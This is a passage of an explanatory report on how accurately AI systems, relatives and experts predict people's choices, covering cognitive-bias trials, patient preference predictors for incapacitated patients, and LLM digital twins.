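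Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected the patients and made his hunches appear correct.

A professional's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young officer, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he knew each one well, even after the training school's results showed his assessments had almost no predictive value. The same person can be expert at one task and poor at a related one. Nadia's sister has had thirty years of quick feedback about Nadia's moods but has probably never watched her move to a new city. A career counsellor learns within weeks whether a client gets the job, but seldom hears whether the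 client is still glad to have taken it five years later.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms beat people when the clues are weak, because people miss them or use them inconsistently. Algorithms also win when the clues are so good that almost any careful judge would be right, because people's attention sometimes lapses. Skilled people have their best chance on problems between these extremes, like the nurses'.

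### What favours an AI

An AI system is more likely to do better than a person when many people have already faced nearly the same choice and someone has recorded how it turned out. Lending has both features, and Kahneman and Klein consider it a clear success for algorithms. Few borrowers default, which makes defaulters hard for a loan officer to spot, and the algorithms that replaced most loan officers made decisions faster, cheaper and less dependent on the applicant's race or gender. Conditions must also stay similar. A system that learnt from house purchases when interest rates were 1% may give bad advice when they are 6%.

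Heavy calculation helps the AI too. On savings of 100,000 that grow by 5% a year before fees, the difference between a yearly fee of 0.4% and one of 1.2% comes to about 79,000 after thirty years. Few people can work that out in their heads, and an adviser who earns commission on the more expensive fund has little reason to do it for them. (A chatbot's operator might earn commission as well, so the tester should check.)

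The AI should also do well where people make known errors. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioural science to policy, tested this on 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Its paper *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares people who decided alone with people who had help from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. Of those with help, one group could click for advice, a second saw it automatically, and a third got a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.

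For the group that saw direct advice, three of the four biases shrank:

- *Sunk costs.* People had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard that a better room was free. Without advice, a large non-refundable payment made them 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than a small deposit did. With advice, the difference was 16 points.
- *Outcome bias.* A taxi driver takes the route that makes 11% of drivers late, when the alternative makes 15% late. If the passenger missed the flight anyway, 32 points more people switched to the worse route next time. With advice, 10 points more did.
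- *Anchoring.* People guessed how many babies are born in the US each day after seeing either 100 or 50,000, which BIT told them was a random number. The higher number raised the median guess by about 24,000 without advice and about 2,000 with it.

The fourth bias, the decoy effect, got worse with advice. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive bundle of print and online. Half of them also saw a decoy, print alone for the same price as the bundle, which nobody has reason to choose. Among people without advice, adding the decoy cut the share choosing the online subscription by about 10 points and didn't make the bundle any more popular. Among people with advice, it cut that share by about 30 points. BIT found in its own trials that the model could recognise the decoy, explain the trick, and still recommend the bundle because it was obviously better than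 the decoy.

In the three successes, the right answer follows from the question or from a fact the model can supply: the money is gone, 11 is less than 15, and the US has about 9,900 births a day. The magazine question doesn't include whether a particular reader wants print. The model could have asked, but it used the comparison the seller had set up.

Uneven dropout is a serious problem for these results. Only 70% of those who saw direct advice finished the survey, compared with 94% of those who didn't, and BIT calculates that under the worst assumptions about the people who left, some effects could shrink a lot or reverse. The benefit also didn't last, as the groups showed no significant difference in bias when everyone later faced similar questions without AI. Much stronger models have come out since the study and may well handle the decoy better.

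### Lives that nobody could predict

For some outcomes, so much information is missing that it hardly matters whether a human or an AI makes the prediction. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how American families would be faring on six outcomes when their child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also had the outcomes at 15 for half of the families, and predicted them for the rest.

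The organisers scored predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. *R*² equals 1 minus the error on the scale used above for Nadia's advisers, so the 0.19 for grades is an error of 0.81. The invented sister and chatbot, with errors of 0.45 and 0.37, are far better forecasters than any of these teams. A model with just four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the winners.

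The teams' predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the truth, which suggests they shared a problem no individual team could fix. The main problem may have been a lack of data on each family, but 2,121 training cases were also too few to learn how thousands of variables interact. No parents or teachers made forecasts for the Challenge, so its results don't show whether someone who knew the child would have done better.

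Later work has made only modest progress with this kind of data. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, using up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen method did no better than guessing the average. *R*² reached 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. A formula with one variable typically came within 0.01 of the elaborate methods.

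Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning and no language models. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tuned a mid-sized language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey to predict the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. Most of the improvement was in timing, since the scores for the type of event alone were 61.6% and 58.2%. Some events are also easy to guess. For people who start military service, for example, the next event is nearly always finishing it. The next event is easier to predict than a teenager's grades six years ahead, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

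None of these studies used a model as strong as the ones people now consult. A stronger model might reduce bias and noise considerably, but it can't recover facts that nobody recorded.

### What favours the person

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for such facts, including many for whom the winning model's predictions had been badly wrong. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 out of 4 for a girl they call Lola, and she got 3.75. The survey had not recorded that an elderly neighbour looked after her before school, or that her grandparents gave her an address in a better school district. Another girl, Hennessey, had said in the survey that she and her mother were "not very close", the lowest of four options. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, and she got 1.25.

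Lola and Hennessey knew these things, and a chatbot that asked the right questions might have learnt them. But some of the missing facts hadn't happened yet. A boy called Charles did badly in the term that counted because he had started attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. When Charles was nine, neither he nor his mother could have known that would happen. Unrecorded facts give the person an advantage over the AI, but unforeseeable events put every judge at the same disadvantage.

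People also have an advantage when their situation is rare, because the AI has few similar cases to learn from. In the Challenge, nearly all teams did worst on the families furthest from the average, such as those that had lost their homes. People can at least notice that their situation is unusual, which Kahneman and Klein regard as a mark of expertise. But they may see exceptions too readily. Meehl's clinicians knew the details of each case and still predicted less accurately than formulas that left out many of those details.

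The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that forecasting in the usual way can't settle certain choices. People cannot know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and having one may change what they care about. Suppose a woman judges by her present values that her life would be a 7 out of 10 without a child and a 5 with one. After becoming a mother, she rates her life at 8 and thinks a childless life would have been a 4. An AI could predict all four ratings correctly, but they wouldn't settle what it should recommend, because life without a child rates higher by her present values and life with one rates higher by her later values.

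Asking parents doesn't resolve this, since they answer with the values that parenthood gave them. Paul suggests treating the decision as a choice about whether to discover who one would become. The person has the best claim to make that choice, even though people often forecast their own feelings badly. An AI can still help with the parts that don't depend on whose values count, such as medical risks and the cost of childcare.

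### A checklist for three decisions

Before running a test, a tester can answer the questions below and write down whether they expect the AI or the human to do better. The entries are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Question | Pension plan | Treatment choice | Having a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have many people faced nearly the same choice? | Yes | Yes for common illnesses | Yes, but in very different circumstances |
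| Does anyone record how it turned out? | Returns and fees, yes | Survival usually, regret rarely | Parents' satisfaction, but not the life they gave up |
| Does it need heavy calculation? | Yes | Some, to combine risks | Little beyond the budget |
| Do people make known errors, or advisers have a stake? | Savers neglect the distant future, and some advisers earn commission | Healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt | Partners and relatives often want a particular answer |
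| How much depends on unrecorded facts? | Little | A good deal | Most of it |
| Will the choice change what the person values? | Hardly | Sometimes | Very likely |
| Expected winner | AI | AI on the odds, patient on how much each outcome matters | The person |

For the pension, the AI still needs a few private facts, such as a serious illness or plans to retire abroad, but a short questionnaire can collect them. For medical treatment, the tester should score predicting the outcomes separately from judging how much they would matter to the patient. If a violinist is considering an operation, an AI may estimate the chance of nerve damage better than she or even her surgeon can, but she knows better than the AI or the surgeon how losing the feeling in two fingers would affect her life.

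Even the simpler task of predicting who will have a child depends heavily on asking people. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population register did, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

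## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key medical decision comes up, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to predict what the patient would choose. These cases are therefore the clearest test of how well an AI system can predict a person's own choice. Researchers have also been measuring the accuracy of surrogates' predictions for decades, which provides a human baseline.

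### What a surrogate has to predict

Suppose Nadia's father, Elias, has a stroke at 71. He can't speak or follow a conversation, he has caught pneumonia, and the doctors ask Nadia whether to put him on a ventilator. Under substituted judgement, she should give the answer Elias would give. Under the other common standard, *best interests*, she should choose what would benefit him most, based on what a reasonable person in his position would want. The two answers can differ, because Elias may dread depending on others so much that he would refuse a ventilator most people would accept.

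Funer and Hempeler describe the usual order of priority, which starts with anything the patient said or wrote about the treatment, ideally in an advance directive (a document that records such wishes). Substituted judgement comes next. The decision is based on the patient's best interests only when nobody knows enough about the patient to attempt substituted judgement.

Many surrogates don't keep to this order. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mostly of educated white American women, in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewers asked 26 experienced surrogates about prediction software, and the five who would not use it said they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.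 Scoring such surrogates against the patient's choice tests them on a prediction they weren't trying to make.

"What the patient would choose" is also ambiguous. A patient might refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, think a predictor should disregard the fear and pick the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. But testers score predictions against what people say they would choose, so they would mark a predictor wrong for correctly picking that treatment.

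### How often surrogates are right

Researchers can't score predictions about patients like Elias directly. He may die without regaining capacity, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. So they usually describe a hypothetical illness to people who can still decide, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask a relative to guess the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine and probably won't wake up. Researchers ask whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

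Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports a margin of error of 63% to 72%, and adds that surrogates scored 79% on scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% on scenarios involving dementia, the kind of case in which patients actually need a surrogate.

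Relatives the patient had chosen did no better at predicting treatment choices than the next of kin, and physicians did worse than either. Discussing treatment beforehand didn't help in the studies Shalowitz and colleagues summarise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists two small studies from the 1990s in which it did, so it may help somewhat. Median agreement across that review's studies was 71%.

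A figure like 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how much patients agree with one another. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a sudden stroke, and the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time. The published counts also give the score that always guessing the patients' commoner choice would have earned:

| Choice offered | Surrogates right | Always guessing the commoner choice |
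|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

Knowing the patient seems to have added nothing here. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares observed agreement with the agreement two people would reach by chance, given how often each says yes:

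kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the first choice, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates wanted the drug, so they would agree 95.1% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the last choice, kappa is −0.02. The guesser in the table has the advantage of knowing which choice was more common, which a surrogate has to work out.

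Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only about 70% of preferences for end-of-life care are stable over time, even among patients with advance directives. If the changes were only inconsistency, the earlier retest calculation would put the highest possible score for predicting a later answer between 70% and 82%. Surrogates in these studies mostly predict answers given at about the same time, so the limit for them is probably higher. Some of the changes must also be real shifts in preference. People often adapt to illness better than they expect, so after living with an illness, Elias might not make the same refusal he wrote down at 60.

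### From a single rule to a trained model

Shalowitz and colleagues wondered whether a prediction that used no personal knowledge of the patient could be as accurate as the relatives' predictions. In opinion surveys, most Americans said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a permanent coma but would accept treatment for even a small chance of recovery. The researchers used these surveys to write one rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not.

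The rule gives every patient in the same condition the same answer, yet it did as well as patients' own families on scenarios that these surrogates had already answered. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the usable scenarios were the easier ones. Many scenarios said only that recovery was "unlikely", without giving odds, so the researchers also had to decide how to apply the rule to them.

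In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey a large population about their age, religion, health, values and past experience, and about which treatments they would want in various scenarios. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, the doctor would enter the patient's details and get a probability, such as a 90% chance that he would refuse a ventilator. The surrogate could treat the prediction as one more thing to discuss, or the hospital could follow it unless the surrogate objected, or even require a compelling reason to depart from it.

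A group including Starke and Jox published the first machine-learning patient preference predictor in NEJM AI in 2025. The summary in TUM Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. One used demographic data, the second used facts likely to be in a medical record, and the third added information about the person's preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The researchers used fivefold cross-validation, fitting each model on four-fifths of the people and testing it on the rest, until everyone had been in the test group once. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners.

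Most of this accuracy can be achieved without knowing anything about the individual. In the same survey, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (*I Wish I Knew*, 2025) found that 63.3% of the 667 people they analysed wanted resuscitation. In a larger sample, 65.2% did. Always answering "yes" would therefore have been correct about 65% of the time, and the best model was five or six percentage points more accurate.

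The comparison with partners depends on how one counts people who admit they don't know. Meier and colleagues report that 27.3% of partners gave the wrong answer about resuscitation, but partners could also say they had no idea. About 10% did so on a similar question about life-prolonging treatment. If the share was the same for resuscitation, partners were right 62% of the time overall, but 70% of the time when they ventured an answer, which is almost the model's score. (More than 80% of them felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well.)

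The choices are a questionable target for prediction. The survey asked about resuscitation in people's current health, so the model predicts the wishes of people who are mostly well. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that only 9.3% of the respondents knew that a 70-year-old survives a cardiac arrest outside hospital at most 25% of the time. Those who knew were 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation. A model trained on these answers learns partly from choices based on a misunderstanding, and its accuracy could well fall if it were tested against informed choices.

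### Predictors built on language models

Critics objected that Rid and Wendler's predictor would fail to respect Elias's autonomy because it would treat him according to what people like him want. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024, often called the P4. The developer would collect material Elias produced himself, such as emails, posts, interviews and answers to practice scenarios, preferably with consent he gave while well. The developer would then fine-tune an existing LLM, which means training it further on this material so that its answers shift towards his. The surrogate and doctors could ask the resulting digital twin about the ventilator and weigh its answer and stated reasons with everything else they know.

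Earp and colleagues had not finished a full prototype by early 2026. To support their proposal, they cite a study in which LLMs answered survey questions for 1,052 Americans after reading long interviews with them, and they suggest that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the 85% is relative to how often participants gave the same answers themselves two weeks later. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, the LLMs' raw accuracy would be 85% of that, or 68%, the same as the surrogates' score.

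Direct tests of LLMs on treatment choices were less impressive at first. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4, now an old model, a sample of a patient's choices between pairs of treatments and had it predict the rest. It was right 70.5% of the time. In another experiment, its accuracy was 53% after five sample questions and 64% after ten, then stopped improving. A later abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, describes the roughly 70% as accuracy for average choices in data where patients had similar preferences. This leaves open whether an LLM can predict how one patient differs from another.

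*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that LLMs can predict patients' treatment choices well. The researchers asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, then showed LLMs 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict others. The examples barely improved the LLMs' predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 76% to 82% of the time, so the examples contained enough information, but the LLMs failed to use it. These were moral choices about strangers, though, and people may be more or less predictable in choices about their own deaths.

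The highest early figure came from a prototype in Singapore. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an agent built on GPT-4o to speak for them. Participants entered their goals and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life, then went through five scenarios about resuscitation. In each scenario, they made their own choice, saw the agent's, and said whether it matched what they would want. They said yes in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, cites this figure as the agreement between participants and an early prototype.

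The agent matched the choices participants had made beforehand in only 56 of 75 cases (74.7%). In nine of the other 19, the participant read the agent's reasoning and then accepted a prediction that was the opposite of what they had just chosen. They may have learnt something from the reasoning, or merely been persuaded by it. Always guessing the more common choice in each scenario would have been right in 53 cases, so the agent's advantage over that method was three predictions.

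### Training on dilemmas

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported a much larger advantage over human surrogates. They studied 12 patient–surrogate pairs, using a system that learns from ratings of a patient's values, the patient's decisions in medical dilemmas, and free-text answers. The system correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices, while surrogates predicted 55.0% unaided and 61.7% with the system's help. Adding the dilemma decisions and free text to the value ratings raised the system's accuracy by 15 points.

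The percentages are consistent with 60 predictions each, five for each of the 12 patients, with the system getting 49 right, the surrogates alone 33, and the surrogates with help 37. No smaller multiple of 12 gives all three percentages. If the 60 predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 89% for the system and about 42% to 67% for the surrogates alone.

The answers can't be fully independent, because a system that misunderstands one patient is likely to get several of that patient's answers wrong. With five answers each, the effective number of predictions is

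60 / (1 + 4*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between successes on the same patient. If *r* is 0.25, the 60 predictions carry as much information as 30 independent ones, and the system's interval widens to between 65% and 92%. If each patient's answers were all right or all wrong together, there would in effect be 12 predictions and an interval from 53% to 95%.

The gap between the system and the surrogates is less fragile than either score. It depends only on the cases where exactly one of them was right, and the system was right in 16 more of these than the surrogates were. At worst, the split was 27 to 11, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1.4% of the time. But that calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. With 12 patients, four poor surrogates who each got four fewer answers right than the system would account for the entire gap. These surrogates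 also did worse than the usual 68%, either because the dilemmas were hard or because they knew the patients less well than most relatives do. Against a 68% baseline, the gap would be 14 points instead of 27.

Always guessing the more common choice could have scored 50% or more, depending on how evenly the patients' choices split. The same strategy scores about 65% in the Swiss survey, 71% in the Singapore prototype and 81% in the stroke study. If it had scored 75% here, it would have been right in 45 cases, only four fewer than the system.

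The 15-point gain from adding scenario decisions and free text is better evidence that the system had learnt something about each patient, because both versions predicted the same people's choices. The gain is a net nine correct predictions. Luck is an unlikely explanation if the extra material corrected nine errors and caused none. But if it corrected 15 and caused six, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

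With the system's help, the surrogates got four more answers right, but they would have got 16 more right if they had adopted all of its answers. Because relatives will usually make the final decision, the surrogates' 61.7% accuracy with help may be a better guide to how often patients would get the treatment they wanted than the system's 81.7%.

### Are such predictors unnecessary or unhelpful?

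Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that even a well-built personalised predictor has no good use. Such a predictor is meant to predict the patient's choice accurately, based on the patient's own values. Marchegiani distinguishes cases where the patient's data contain evidence relevant to the decision from cases where they don't.

Suppose Elias once emailed a friend that he would never want to live on a ventilator. Nadia can read that email herself. A model fine-tuned on his writing would lose whom he was writing to, when, and whether he was joking, so its answer would be weaker evidence than the email. If Elias only ever wrote about football and his garden, the model would still answer, probably in something like his voice, but the answer would come from patterns in the general population, and Nadia might mistake it for his view.

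Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would go through the patient's messages and records, pull out the passages relevant to the decision, and show them word for word with their dates and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker if accuracy is what matters. A rule taken from opinion polls matched families' predictions, and a demographic model predicted resuscitation choices better than partners did, so a prediction based on the general population can help a surrogate who would otherwise do no better. Marchegiani objects separately that such a prediction doesn't rest on the patient's own values. But her worry about misleading answers has some support. In Singapore, people accepted the reverse of their own decision nearly half the times the agent proposed it, even though they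 could check the proposal against what they had chosen a minute earlier. Nadia would have no such check on what the model said about her father.

The first half assumes that evidence is easy to interpret once someone has found it. That is true of the email about the ventilator. But Elias might instead have accepted dialysis in one practice scenario, refused a feeding tube in another, and written that he doesn't want to be a burden but hopes to see a grandchild. Marchegiani counts material like this as relevant, including remarks about risk or religious values, but none of it settles whether he would want the ventilator. People often weigh scattered clues inconsistently, as the clinicians did when formulas built from their own judgements outperformed them. The gain from dilemmas in Thiha and colleagues' study suggests that a system can extract something from such evidence, though 12 patients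 are too few to be confident.

A tester could check whether the predictor is unnecessary by giving one group of surrogates the patient's own answers and remarks, word for word, and another group the system's prediction from the same material. If the first group did as well as the system, Marchegiani would be right about patients who leave good evidence.

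## Telling knowledge of one person from knowledge of the average person

Relatives who predicted a patient's choice of stroke treatment did worse than a rule that always guesses the commoner choice. A little arithmetic explains how that can happen. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. Two people picked at random agree if both prefer A or both prefer B, so the chance that they agree is

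0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Another person's choice therefore matches yours 58% of the time on average, while always guessing A matches it 70% of the time. Always guessing A uses no information about you, but it avoids the errors that come from another person's unusual tastes. A sister who assumes that Nadia wants what she herself would want is in the same position as the random other person, so she has to know something about Nadia just to match the rule's accuracy.

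Always guessing A is an average-person prediction, which uses only what most people, or most similar people, prefer. LLMs are trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people want, so a model could be very good at such predictions, and more accurate than relatives and professionals, while knowing nothing about the person asking. That may be enough when nearly everyone wants the same thing, but guessing A is wrong for Nadia if she is one of the 30%.

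### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of Americans with those of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. People read two life stories, each a few paragraphs about someone's work, family, friendships and death, and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The researchers started from 28 stories and randomly varied the main character's age at death (60 to 90), income (two-thirds to four-thirds of a set amount for the occupation), and whether they had a hard time at work.

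About 3,000 people made 31,272 choices between pairs of options. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, either immediately or after reasoning. The researchers ran the model before they published any human results, so it couldn't have been trained on them.

People chose each story about half the time, so the correlation *r* between two sets of choices is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The agreement rate is therefore (1 + *r*)/2. The two rows marked "ideal" are calculations from the study's estimates.

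| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| Ideal: always picks the story most people truly prefer | 0.41 | 71% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| Ideal: knows this person's true preference | 0.70 | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. To explain why, Abdel Haq and colleagues separate noise from real differences in taste. They assume that people sometimes answer from a true preference and otherwise in effect toss a coin. If *e* is the share of answers that are coin tosses, the same person's two answers correlate at (1 − *e*)². Setting this equal to 0.49 gives *e* = 0.30. GPT-5.4 answers at random less often, 9% of the time without reasoning and 6% with it.

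Two people agree with each other less often than one person agrees with himself or herself, so noise can't explain all of their disagreement. The researchers estimate that in an average pair of stories, 80% of people truly prefer one story and 20% the other. Because some answers are random, the observed split is 71% to 29%.

They then estimate how well a model would do if it always knew which story the majority truly preferred but had the same small amount of noise as GPT-5.4. Its choices would correlate with people's at 0.38 or 0.39. GPT-5.4's actual correlations are slightly lower. The researchers estimate from this shortfall that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answers immediately and 92% when it reasons first. These estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be 100% or below 70%.

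Knowledge of the average person could account for all of GPT-5.4's success. The model scored 68%, while someone who knew only what most people want could score 71%. Going from 71% to 85% requires knowledge of the individual. The researchers also tried giving the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to things such as money, work, risk and long life. Neither addition helped much. The researchers say they cannot establish whether LLMs can reveal the preferences of specific individuals, and that it would be wrong to conclude from the correlations that LLMs know our preferences better than we do.

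GPT-5.4 was a good guide to the average American, though. People and the model valued the 28 underlying stories similarly, with an *R*² of 0.84 for the model's immediate answers and 0.58 for its reasoned ones. The random changes also show how much income people would trade for a longer life. The published coefficients imply that GPT-5.4's immediate answers put about 45% more weight on longevity relative to income than people's answers did, though this difference could be sampling error. Where people would give up 10% of their income for some extra years, the model would give up about 14%. After reasoning, it would give up about 21%, a difference from people that is unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning improved the model's predictions of which story people would choose but made its trade-off between income and longevity less like theirs.

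The standard in this study is a stated choice between hypothetical lives, not later well-being.

### From Facebook likes to digital twins

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell used a formula to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from the pages they had liked on Facebook. The predictions correlated with people's ratings of themselves at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. With about ten likes, the formula was more accurate than a work colleague, and with about 300 it matched a spouse.

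The formula did distinguish between people, since one that gave everyone the average score would have had a correlation of zero. Some of what it used may have been group knowledge, because likes also reveal a person's age and sex. The friends were also at a disadvantage because they filled in a much shorter questionnaire. The standard of accuracy was how people rated their own personality, not what is good for them.

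Digital twins are meant to predict much more than personality. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built each twin by giving an LLM one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They calculated accuracy as one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

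| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The model scored 75% accuracy with information about the person and 73% with no information about anyone, so most of its improvement over random answers came from knowing roughly how people in general respond.

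Correlation improved more than accuracy, and Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics answer 3 and 3, while twins built from the full record answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. This can help an adviser decide, for example, which of two clients needs more help. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, now an old model, but the other models tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

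Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report a more favourable result from Germany in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey, which had more than 900 questions and answers per person in 2023 alone. On 183 held-back questions, the twins' best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.59, and twins generally improved with more information. The correlation is nearly three times the one Peng and colleagues found. This is probably partly because the held-back questions came from the same survey, so a person's other answers were often closely relevant, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects.

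Testers also use the word "correlation" for two different calculations. One compares people on a single question, to check whether the twins' answers rank them in the right order. The other compares a single person's answers across questions, to check whether the twin's high and low answers fall on the right ones. A high correlation of the second kind is much easier to get without knowing the person, because nearly everyone agrees more with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy being rude to waiters". In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, correlations within a person were medium to large on a set of decision tasks, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. Peng and colleagues point out that the encouraging correlations reported for the interview-based twins of 1,052 Americans are of the second kind.

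Those twins do show some knowledge of individuals on a general social survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the twins matched people's answers 83% as well as people matched their own when retested, compared with 74% for twins built from demographics alone. But interviews may improve predictions of survey answers without improving predictions of decisions.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an LLM interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the other participants' most common answer was right 40.7% of the time.

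To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model review the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality. With them, the model could name the Myers-Briggs type (a popular classification into 16 personalities) of 54% of people in two guesses, compared with 33% without them. But knowing that Nadia is sociable and conscientious doesn't settle whether she would put her sister ahead of a better job. With 46 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, though probably not one of more than about three points.

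The file's contents therefore matter more than its length. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, a selection of answers closely related to personality predicted people's personality scores almost as well as their complete records did. For Nadia, three earlier decisions about jobs and family might be more useful than an hour spent discussing her character. The gain from medical dilemmas in the study of 12 patients and their surrogates is consistent with this.

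### Compression towards the average

A system that knows little about individuals tends to make similar predictions for everyone. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, September 2026) reports how strongly six current models do this. Each model predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories from each person's circumstances and attitudes.

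All six models correctly predicted that average satisfaction rises with income, and slightly exaggerated the rise. But they made people with similar incomes look far too alike. Within income groups, people's real answers had an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.17 points, compared with 0.86 to 1.64 for the models' predictions. The spread was 24% too small for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 60% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 53% to 59% for the other four.

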